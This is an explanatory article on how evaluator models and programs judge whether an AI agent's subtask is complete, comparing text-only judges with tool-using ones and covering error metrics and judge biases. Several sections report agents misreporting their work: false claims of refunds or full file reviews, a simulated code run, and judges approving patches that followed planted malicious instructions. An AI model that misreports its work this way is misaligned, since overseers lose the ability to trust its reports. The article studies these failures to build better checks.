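# How AI evaluators check whether an agent's subtask is done: judging from the text versus checking with tools

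## What a completion check does in an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Developers often split a long job into subtasks, each with its own goal, and feed the result of one into the next. Before the next subtask starts, an evaluator has to decide whether the last one is finished. The evaluator is usually a second language model, but sometimes an ordinary program. It can judge from the text it is given, or it can first gather more evidence by searching the web, opening files, running code or querying a database.

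*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) is a benchmark of 302 web research tasks. People who did the tasks by hand needed, on average, 272.5 steps per task, spread over 4.3 subtasks. Each subtask has its own instruction and a gold answer, which is a known correct result. Scoring depends on whether the agent reached that result, regardless of which clicks it made. A live service has subtasks but seldom has gold answers, so its evaluator has to judge completion another way.

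### Planner, worker and evaluator

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a pipeline with all the usual roles. The planner, a strong model, reads the whole job, breaks it into subtasks and notes which subtasks need results from others. It also writes pass criteria for each subtask, using short Python tests where a program can check the output (is it a list of numbers?) and plain-language instructions where the check requires a reader (does the summary cover the key claim?). The worker, a smaller and cheaper model, sees its own subtask and inputs but not the overall job. The evaluator applies every criterion, and the subtask fails if it misses any of them.

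A check is a gate when its verdict decides what the pipeline does next. After a pass, VeriMAP moves on to the next subtask. After a fail, the worker tries again using the evaluator's explanation, up to three attempts by default. If all of them fail, the planner reads the record of the run and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. After five such rounds, the system stops and returns a failure report.

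Other systems use different verdicts. In *EvoMAS* (2026), the evaluator returns success, fail or refine, with a confidence score between 0 and 1 and written feedback. After repeated failures, the planner may add, drop or reorder subtasks. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a commercial agent service, includes a verdict for work that the evaluator cannot sensibly grade because the rubric (the list of criteria) does not fit the task. Work that needs revision goes back to the agent for three rounds by default and twenty at most, and then the session goes idle. None of these three systems has a separate verdict for asking a human, but a failure report or an idle session still ends up with a person. A designer who wants that person involved sooner can send them low-confidence verdicts.

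Retrying can cause harm. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do office and software work, that some actions have a further effect every time they run. A worker that sends a message, fails its check and starts over may send the message twice. They advise inspecting the current state before deciding whether to keep, repair or repeat the action.

Splitting a job into subtasks without checking them can give worse results than not splitting it at all. In tests by Xu, Mitra and their colleagues, the small model GPT-4o mini working alone solved 90.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. As a worker under a stronger planner, with no checks between subtasks, it solved 57.2%. Adding a general-purpose evaluator raised this to 87.0%, and VeriMAP, in which the planner writes the criteria, reached 93.6%. On a set of hard programming tasks, the general-purpose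 evaluator did not improve accuracy, although it had tools and could run code. Accuracy stayed at 28.4%, compared with 40.5% for VeriMAP. Checks also trigger retries and new plans, so these comparisons measure the whole loop rather than the accuracy of the verdicts. Still, they suggest that an evaluator needs specific criteria to check against.

Some teams define "done" before any work begins. In a coding system that Anthropic described in a March 2026 engineering post, the worker proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. For one stage of a game-making program, the level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

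### Why the worker's word is not enough

The easiest check is to ask the worker whether it has finished, but its answer can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer a $686 refund had gone to their card, when the database held no record of it. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 public records of customer-service runs, where a program compares the final database with the correct one. Among the failed runs, the agent asserted success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was only 3% in telecom, possibly because a simulated user could verify the result independently, though one such domain cannot prove this. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, coding agents end by writing a status of success or fail to a database. Advani excluded agent designs that always write success,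 and 75.8% of the remaining failed runs with a status were still wrongly marked as successes.

These figures are all shares of failed runs. Across the whole customer-service collection, 616 runs, about 6%, were false successes, so a worker's report of success is usually true. But the report is least informative for failed runs, which a gate is meant to catch.

Agents also misreport their work when nothing prevents them from finishing it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and report what the review had covered. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. A program used the tool calls to identify which files the agent had opened, and a judge model compared that list with the agent's final reply and saved report.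 A file counted as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared on the agent's screen. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

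Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to grade their own designs. The agents confidently praised mediocre work. Using a separate evaluator did not fix this by itself. In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. But Anthropic's engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the worker critical of its own output.

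An agent can also fail to report that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), on agents that act in simulated physical spaces, describes some models that report success after making no progress and others that reach the goal but don't stop. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but didn't end 201 of them properly, mostly moving about instead.

"Done" can refer to several different states. In *Work Agents*, Xu and colleagues distinguish an attempted action, which the agent has issued; an accepted call, which the interface has acknowledged; a committed effect, which shows in the target file or database; and a verified effect, which somebody has also checked against the requirement. An "OK" from a tool shows only that the call was accepted, but the worker's report may well read as though the effect had been verified.

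### One price, one file, no messages

In an invented example, a buyer wants to compare three coffee grinders without any seller learning of it. Earlier subtasks have found two of the prices. The next is to find the third grinder's current price, save all three prices in prices.csv, and contact nobody. The worker replies that the grinder costs $149, that it saved the file, and that it wrote to no one.

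The price is a fact about the world, which someone can check by loading the seller's own page close to the time of the run. A month-old copy of the page or a comparison site is not enough. The page text saved in the worker's record is also good evidence, at least of what the page showed when the worker loaded it.

Whether prices.csv exists is part of the environment state, meaning what is true in files, databases, applications or web pages after the run, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. An evaluator can check this by opening the file. In a nearly identical example, Anthropic's documentation recommends the criterion "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good." However, a file with 419 in place of 149 would meet that criterion, so checking the file's form does not verify the price.

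The claim that the agent contacted nobody is about what it did during the run, so it can't be checked against the seller's page or the file. The evidence has to come from the trajectory (the record of the agent's reasoning, actions, tool calls and observations) or from the logs of the services it used. Because the claim is negative, the record has to be complete. An agent with an empty outbox could still have sent a message through a contact form on a seller's website.

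Who writes the record also matters. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built on the model o3-mini had only simulated running a calculation in a code interpreter. They want the judge to see the whole trajectory, including tool calls, rather than only what the user sees. The framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) goes further and takes evidence only from channels that the agents cannot manipulate: logs of every tool call, resource access and message between components, and snapshots of the environment before and after the run.

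*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, records the agent's actions, the logs of the services it called, and a snapshot of what exists at the end. It also lists 125 forbidden actions across 86 of the tasks. If one of them appears in the tool calls or the service logs, the whole task scores zero, however good the result. A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that this procedure detected. For the grinder subtask, such a rule would forbid every tool that can send a message.

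### Two kinds of evaluator

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give formal definitions of both ways of checking. A fixed-context judge computes its verdict from what it receives:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the work under evaluation, such as the worker's reply, perhaps with the trajectory attached. $C$ is the context the designer supplies with it, such as the subtask's instruction and a rubric. The evaluator reaches the verdict $\hat{y}$ from $x$ and $C$ alone.

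A tool-using evaluator goes through a loop before it decides:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid n_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad n_{t+1} = u(n_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g(n_T)$$

The evaluator's notes at step $t$, written $n_t$, start as the work plus any initial context. The policy $\pi$ uses the notes to pick an action $a_t$, such as opening prices.csv. The action returns an observation $o_t$, such as two rows where there should be three. The update $u$ adds this to the notes, and the loop repeats until step $T$, when $g$ turns the notes into a verdict. The policy may be a fixed checklist or may choose each action based on the last observation, and $T$ may be set in advance or left open. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show a simple example, a grader for research briefs that fetches every cited web address and checks every quotation.

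The term "Agent-as-a-Judge" is somewhat broader than "tool-using evaluator". You et al. also apply it to evaluators that retrieve no outside information but carry out a targeted check, or that reconsider a judgment after reading another evaluator's reasons. It does not cover asking the same overall question several times and taking a vote.

The argument for the loop is that the pair $(x, C)$ may lack the evidence needed for a verdict. Sometimes the missing evidence is the state of the environment. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, a messaging task counts as complete only when the message is in the phone's SMS database, and a transcript of the run may not show that. In other cases, the judge needs a fact that the model lacks, such as whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. Without that fact, the judge relies on its training data and may mark down a valid answer because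 it is new.

In the grinder case, suppose two runs end in the same reply, but prices.csv exists after only one of them, and the judge sees only the instruction and the reply. Then $x$ and $C$ are identical, so the judge has no basis for treating the runs differently. If it gives both the same verdict, it is wrong about one of them, and neither a larger model nor a better prompt can help. Surface cues, such as a confident tone, may determine which error it makes. A designer can reduce this problem by including more of the run's record in $C$.

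By the same reasoning, a tool action helps an evaluator only if it would return different observations when the subtask is done and when it isn't. Opening the file distinguishes these two runs, but it would not show whether a worker had emailed a seller.

Both kinds of evaluator are recent. Older automatic scores counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, which works poorly for open-ended questions. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, in which a strong language model grades chatbot answers, and Liu and colleagues published a similar method, G-Eval. In *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field, Yu (2025) notes that GPT-4's verdicts on such benchmarks often correlated with human preferences at 0.8 to 0.9. Evaluating agents with agents dates from October 2024, when Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues tested it in *Agent-as-a-Judge* on DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks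 with 365 requirements. Their evaluator agreed with a consensus of human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain model judge. By January 2026 there were enough such systems for You and colleagues to publish the first version of their survey.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Agreement percentages like these need some care. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 subtasks, and a later inspection establishes which of them were really complete:

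| | Evaluator passes it | Evaluator fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really complete | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Not complete | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The evaluator is right on 88 of 100 subtasks. It wrongly passes 8 of the 20 incomplete subtasks, a false accept rate of 40%, and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 complete ones, a false reject rate of 5%. For a gate, the false accept rate usually matters more, because later subtasks build on the bad result and the errors add up over a long chain. A false reject usually only wastes work, but it can do more harm if the retry repeats an action such as sending a message.

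Precision is the share of passes that are correct, 76 of 84, or 90%. Recall is the share of complete subtasks that pass, 76 of 80, or 95%. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 0.93, even though the evaluator passes two in five of the failed subtasks. An evaluator that passed every subtask would score 0.89 on the same set. If failure is the positive class instead, precision is 12 of 16, recall is 12 of 20, and F1 drops to 0.67. Papers differ on which class they count as positive, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

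Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected if the evaluator gave out the same number of passes at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / 0.296, or 0.59. The evaluator that passes everything has a kappa of exactly zero. Similar raw agreement gives a higher kappa when the classes are balanced. Advani compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 failed runs, half with each label, and found 91.5% agreement. Chance agreement is 50%, so the formula gives a kappa of 0.83, though Advani reports 0.86.

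Raw agreement can be very misleading. On DevAI, one of the three coding agents that Zhuge and colleagues tested met only 6.55% of the requirements when the experts took prerequisites into account. An evaluator that rejected all of that agent's work without reading it would have agreed with the experts 93% of the time.

Precision also depends on how often the worker completes its subtasks. If the evaluator in the table keeps its error rates but the worker completes only half of its subtasks, 30% of the passes are wrong instead of 10%. A precision figure from one pipeline therefore does not apply to another with a weaker or stronger worker, though the false accept and false reject rates might.

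## Judging from the text alone: surface cues and missing evidence

A fixed-context judge reads one prompt and returns one verdict. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) includes the complete prompts for a judge that audits a customer-service agent handling refunds. The prompt opens with the eight-point procedure the agent should have followed, including verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, and confirming eligibility before paying. It then tells the judge that it will see only the request and the agent's final reply, and that it must decide whether the reply is a correct and complete resolution. It next lists six failure types and instructs the judge to state a confidence between 0.5 (a coin flip) and 1. The request and the reply come last.

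The judge returns a short structured record containing its reasoning, a true-or-false field for "faulty", a failure type and its confidence. The reasoning comes first so that the verdict can draw on it, since a language model writes from left to right. In a pipeline, a program would read the true-or-false field to decide whether to start the next subtask. With Mohammadi's other prompt, the judge also receives every thought, tool call and result, and has to check each step in order and name the first one that went wrong.

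For the coffee grinder subtask, the prompt would contain the instruction, the worker's reply and perhaps a few criteria. The judge could confirm that the reply gives a price, mentions prices.csv and reports no contact with sellers, but it could not open the file.

A judge that sees only the text can go wrong because surface cues sway it, or because the prompt lacks the evidence needed to tell whether the subtask is done. Better models and clearer instructions can help with surface cues but not with missing evidence.

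### Length and style

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. The preference for length has since shrunk, at least in plain text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark from Zheng's team. Every judge had a length bias below 0.011, and 17 of them were below 0.005. Studies from around 2023 reported effects about ten times as large.

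Other recent results are less reassuring. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges still preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down padding but still rewarded answers that were longer because they were more complete. A pipeline needs this behaviour because a reply that covers all of a subtask may well be longer than one that covers half of it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found that padding an answer without changing its meaning affected verdicts more than swapping the order of the answers did.

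All three measured these effects by having judges compare two answers to the same question. A completion check usually looks at a single piece of work, so position bias doesn't arise and length can't decide between two similar answers. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how much a long reply would help a failed subtask pass the check.

### Confident claims of success

A confident tone is a more serious problem for completion checks, because many failed runs end in a false claim of success. Advani gave five judges 295 customer-service runs and tried five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that called for a turn-by-turn review. The judges were scored by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the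 best score, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.58 with the message left in, and the checklist made no difference. Adding the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent had not seen, gave 0.63.

Three of the judges rated runs that ended in a confident claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended by admitting failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence, much stronger than a claim of success. But the AUROC figures show that these judges could barely tell true claims of success from false ones. The test also penalised any judge that trusts tone, because Advani picked out false successes by their confident closing language but included true successes however they ended.

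The text did contain useful clues. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in labelled runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Reviewing the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier's AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

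Advani also reports that judges did little better than guessing on AppWorld, where they read only a coding agent's sequence of calls. He suggests that the judges took a long sequence as a sign of success. The result is hard to interpret because the test contained only failed runs, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed would also have scored about 0.5.

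Judges also accept more failures when an agent's written reasoning overstates its progress, as *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found.

### Judging one's own work

Many pipelines use the same model as worker and evaluator. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured what this does to false accepts. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria that model $G$'s work really fails but judge $J$ marks as met. They then compare the judge's leniency towards its own work with its average leniency towards the set $S$ of models from other families:

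$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J,G)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the criteria its own outputs failed and 10% of those other models' outputs failed, the ratio is 1.5.

They tested twelve judges on objective criteria that a program can check. For programming problems, each criterion was a hidden test, and the judge had to decide from reading alone whether the code would pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B about 6 and GPT-5 about 20, while several other judges were close to 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio describes how its few errors were distributed. On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced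 the bias but didn't remove it.

A model can favour its own work without being biased towards itself, because a model that misunderstands a problem as a worker will probably misunderstand it in the same way as an evaluator. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference reflects work that really is better, and that the harmful part persists mainly where the judge does badly on the task itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues compared how judges vote on their own answers and on another model's answers when the judge can't solve the question. With this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Whatever the cause, an evaluator that shares the worker's misunderstanding will still miss the resulting error, so using a second model as the evaluator helps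 to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

How well a model judges its own work also depends on where in the conversation it does so. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote software patches and then rated whether the patches were correct. When a model rated its patch in a fresh session, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the session where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings were inflated more for broken patches than for working ones. In one security test, a model rating its own work in this way was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

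Explicitly telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the effect by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The simplest remedy is therefore to start the evaluator in a new session and present the work as outside material.

### Faults that never reach the reply

Even an evaluator with no such biases needs the relevant evidence. To measure what a judge loses when it sees only the reply, Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk with seven tools. A scripted agent handled every request correctly, and a program then introduced one fault at a time and replayed the altered run. Mohammadi mixed the resulting 300 faulty runs, 50 of each type, with 100 correct ones. Because the program introduced the faults, people didn't have to label them.

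Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model, judged all 400 runs twice, once with only the request and the reply, and once with every step and instructions to check each one. The table gives the share of runs it flagged as faulty.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Judge sees the reply only | Judge checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
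| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (false alarms) | n/a | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged three quarters of the wrong refunds, but it couldn't have told them from correct ones, because its prompt for the first four faults was identical to its prompt for the correct run. It flagged many refund replies whether or not the refund was right, including 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds.

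Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged and subtracts the share of matching correct runs that it also flagged. The result, called paired discrimination, is zero for all four of these faults, 0.66 for stopping early, and only 0.16 for an invented promise. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the detection rates for the first four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, but paired discrimination stayed at zero.

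A high detection rate can also come from a judge that flags nearly everything. Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, checked every step and flagged 99% of the faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

An evaluator's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. When the 14B model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the first four faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. With the reply-only instruction, it still caught every refund made for the wrong amount or without an eligibility check, but it missed most cases in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy.

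Yet the judge checked every step without checking the agent's reply against those steps. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented promises in the test, the judge caught one, a voucher, every time, but it caught only one of the 42 cases involving the other three. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without measurable gain, because most of the misses occurred in all three.

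The perfect scores in the table also depend on the faults being artificial. Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker failed 13 of the runs, all for stopping early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the model had looked up the order and then stopped, with a reply that read as if the request had been resolved. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The zeros for unseen faults would hold for any model that reads only the request and reply. The other rates come from small models on a single simulated desk.

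### Tool calls lost on the way to the judge

A judge may not be shown every step, even when the designer intends it to be. Agents often leave the text of a message empty and put the action in a separate structured field. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined an evaluation pipeline that copied the message text and tool results into the judge's prompt but dropped every structured tool call. For 53 of the 60 steps evaluated, the judge's prompt had a blank where the action should have been.

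The pipeline's own checks had all passed. One compared file hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the software recorded its hash, but the file may have been incomplete from the start.

Xia and colleagues restored the missing calls and gave both versions to five judges. Half of the 60 steps were labeled faulty in the benchmark and half sound. Each judge read the run up to a given step and answered yes, no or "cannot decide" when asked whether that step was an error. Each judge did this twice, and a step counts as flagged in the table only if both answers were yes.

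| Judge | Faulty steps flagged, of 30: calls missing → restored | Sound steps flagged, of 30: calls missing → restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 |

With the calls missing, GPT-5.6 Luna seemed good at finding faults, but it flagged slightly more sound steps than faulty ones. Of the completely blank steps, it flagged 20 of 26 faulty ones and 22 of 27 sound ones. Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" both times on all 26 blank faulty steps. That answer is more honest, but the pipeline counted it as no error, so Claude Opus 5 appeared to miss nearly every fault.

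A gate that accepts only pass or fail would hide the same problem. Letting judges abstain helps if someone looks into the abstentions, but three of the other judges often flagged blank steps instead of abstaining. Xia and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't rely on the judge. The test sends the software a message with empty text and an action only in the structured field, then compares the resulting prompt with the original record.

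This pipeline was chosen because the fault had already been found in it, so the study can't show how common such faults are. The judges also had different prompts and settings, so the rows are hard to compare with one another, and the change within each row is more informative.

### Reading a web agent's run

A judge can also see the record of a run and still accept the agent's account of it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks such as shopping, posting to forums and updating IT management software. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and written reasoning to label each run as a success or a failure. Two experts labelled a subset of the runs and agreed 89.3% of the time.

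Of the 12 judges, GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. It recognised 83% of the successful runs. The judges were models from early 2025, and the agents they judged failed often, which lowers precision. For example, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent completed only 42% of its tasks on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

Several of the mistakes began with an agent's false description of its own work. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the claim. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.

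Other mistakes came from reading the task carelessly. In one case, a user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Showing GPT-4o mini more of the final page did not reliably improve its precision, which was 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor a text version of the page, 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and 62.1% with both. The small differences suggest that it relied mainly on the agent's actions and reasoning, which it had in all three cases.

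The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Replacing a model judge with strict text matching may therefore reduce false accepts but increase false rejects.

The experts' labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which introduced the Universal Verifier, an expert rechecked 30 runs labelled as successes and rejected 8 of them. In one of the 8, the task called for a desktop screenshot, but the agent had picked a mobile one.

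### Judging without a gold answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with and without a gold answer, because live pipelines seldom have one. Its 3,808 workplace tasks each require several tool calls in a suitable order, and each task comes in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Five worker models wrote the calls. The judge read the request, a description of the available tools and the worker's calls, then scored the calls 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four qualities: choice of tools, parameter structure, order, and coverage of the whole request.

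A program had already scored the same four qualities by comparing the calls with the gold answer. If $p_i$ is the program's score for one quality of one answer, $\ell_i$ is the judge's, and there are $N$ such scores, then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - |p_i - \ell_i|\right)$$

Alignment fell as the wording became harder, about one and a half times as steeply without the gold answer as with it. When Llama 3.3 70B was the worker and the judges had no gold answer, the six judges' alignment ranged from 94.5% to 95.7% on easy wordings and from 83.3% to 84.6% on hard ones. Verma and colleagues report that, on hard wordings without a gold answer, all six judges scored 77–82% regardless of their size. Results for individual workers range more widely, from 69% to 85%, but the judges' results are close together for any one worker.

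One possible reason is that, under the formula, a judge that gave full marks to everything would score exactly the worker's own average. The prompt without a gold answer tells the judge to start from full marks, so judges that find few faults will all score close to that average, which falls as the worker makes more mistakes. The judges also agreed with one another more often without the gold answer (93% of the time) than with it (79%), even though they were less accurate on hard wordings.

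Changing the starting mark to 0.5 raised alignment by at most 1 point for the three strongest workers, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. So a prompt that gives the worker the benefit of the doubt does the most harm when the worker is weak. Longer reasoning and different temperature settings (which control the randomness of a model's output) made almost no difference. A prompt with a separate instruction for each quality added 4.8 to 6.5 points for one judge-worker pair, but was slightly worse for another pair on hard wordings.

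A gold answer also lowered some judges' alignment, on average by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely and marked down other orders of calls that would have worked equally well. When they gave Gemini the gold answer to a different task, its alignment on medium and hard wordings fell by exactly as much as it did with the correct one. Much of the drop may therefore come from the presence of a reference rather than its content.

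### When the text is enough

Text-only judges do much better when the text holds everything the verdict depends on, most clearly when the criterion is about the text itself. On the simple writing instructions that Pombal and colleagues used, the twelve judges gave the correct verdict on 81% to 91% of individual criteria. A judge can check whether a summary contains commas without using a browser, although an ordinary program would do it with less computation and no errors.

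Reasoning problems can also suit a text-only judge, because a capable model can work out the answer itself. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers in which one is verifiably better. *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa on this test of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges have improved a great deal, so results from GPT-4o understate what current models can do with the same text.

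Short tasks with a clear end state are easier to judge than long ones. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge had 94.6% precision on WorkArena, which consists of basic jobs in office software, but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, which combines such jobs into longer tasks. This favours checking after small subtasks rather than at the end of a long job, although the agents also succeeded less often on the longer tasks, which alone would lower precision.

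Judges can also be good at pointing out where a run went wrong. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators reviewed errors that judges had flagged in 225 runs of customer-service and data-analysis agents. At each step, the judge had the same information as the agent, including the list of tools. Annotators agreed with the strongest judge on where an error occurred roughly 88% of the time, but they agreed with both the location and the explanation only about 65% of the time. This gap matters if the worker has to use the explanation to repair its work. The annotators did not look for errors that the judges had missed, so these figures don't measure how many failed steps a judge would miss.

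## Structured analysis of the recorded run

An evaluator that receives the whole record of a run still has to find the part that decides the verdict, which in a long web task may be one screenshot out of a hundred. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judge models on 1,019 recorded runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop programs. On the 284 hardest runs, most of which human annotators had disagreed about, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The typical mistake was to accept a failed run because the agent had declared success.

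Structured analysis is meant to improve how the evaluator reads the same record. In the notation $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, the inputs $x$ and $C$ stay the same because the evaluator gathers no new information, but $J$ becomes a procedure with many model calls instead of one. The evaluator uses some calls to write criteria, others to look for evidence, and a final one to decide whether the subtask is done.

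### Finding the right screenshot

The judge that came with WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of web tasks, makes a single call. Its input is the agent's final answer and the screenshots (by default only the last 30 if there are too many), but not the list of actions. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and found that it often accepted false statements in the final answer, and that its verdicts matched the human labels less often as runs got longer.

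WebJudge evaluates web agents in three steps. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. A final model call uses the task, the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, partly because such answers often contain invented claims. As a result, it may not notice when an agent finds the information but doesn't pass it on. On runs by six web agents, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge using the same model.

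In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra screenshots hurt a judge's accuracy even when the decisive one is in the prompt. F1 fell as they added more screenshots from the same run, but not when they added the same amount of random image noise, so the drop seems to come from competing content rather than length. More screenshots can still help when the decisive one would otherwise be missing. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a single-call judge did better on the hard OSReward runs when it saw more of the final screenshots.

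SeekJudge separates finding the evidence from reading it. It first turns the run into a short text timeline. Then, for up to eight rounds, one model call picks a screenshot and writes a question about it, and another answers from that image alone. With the same small model, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 71.3%, compared with 66.7% for CUAJudge, which checks key points against many screenshots at once. But its precision was lower, at 56.6% versus 72.0%. That works out to about three times as many false accepts, so a judge with a higher F1 can still be worse at stopping unfinished subtasks from passing.

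### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which researchers there described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* in April 2026, takes this division of work further. It receives the task, every action, every screenshot and the agent's final answer, and proceeds as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before any call has seen the run. Each criterion carries a maximum number of points, and some apply only under a stated condition.
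2. A model scores the rubric once from the text of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
3. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion. The result is a grid with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
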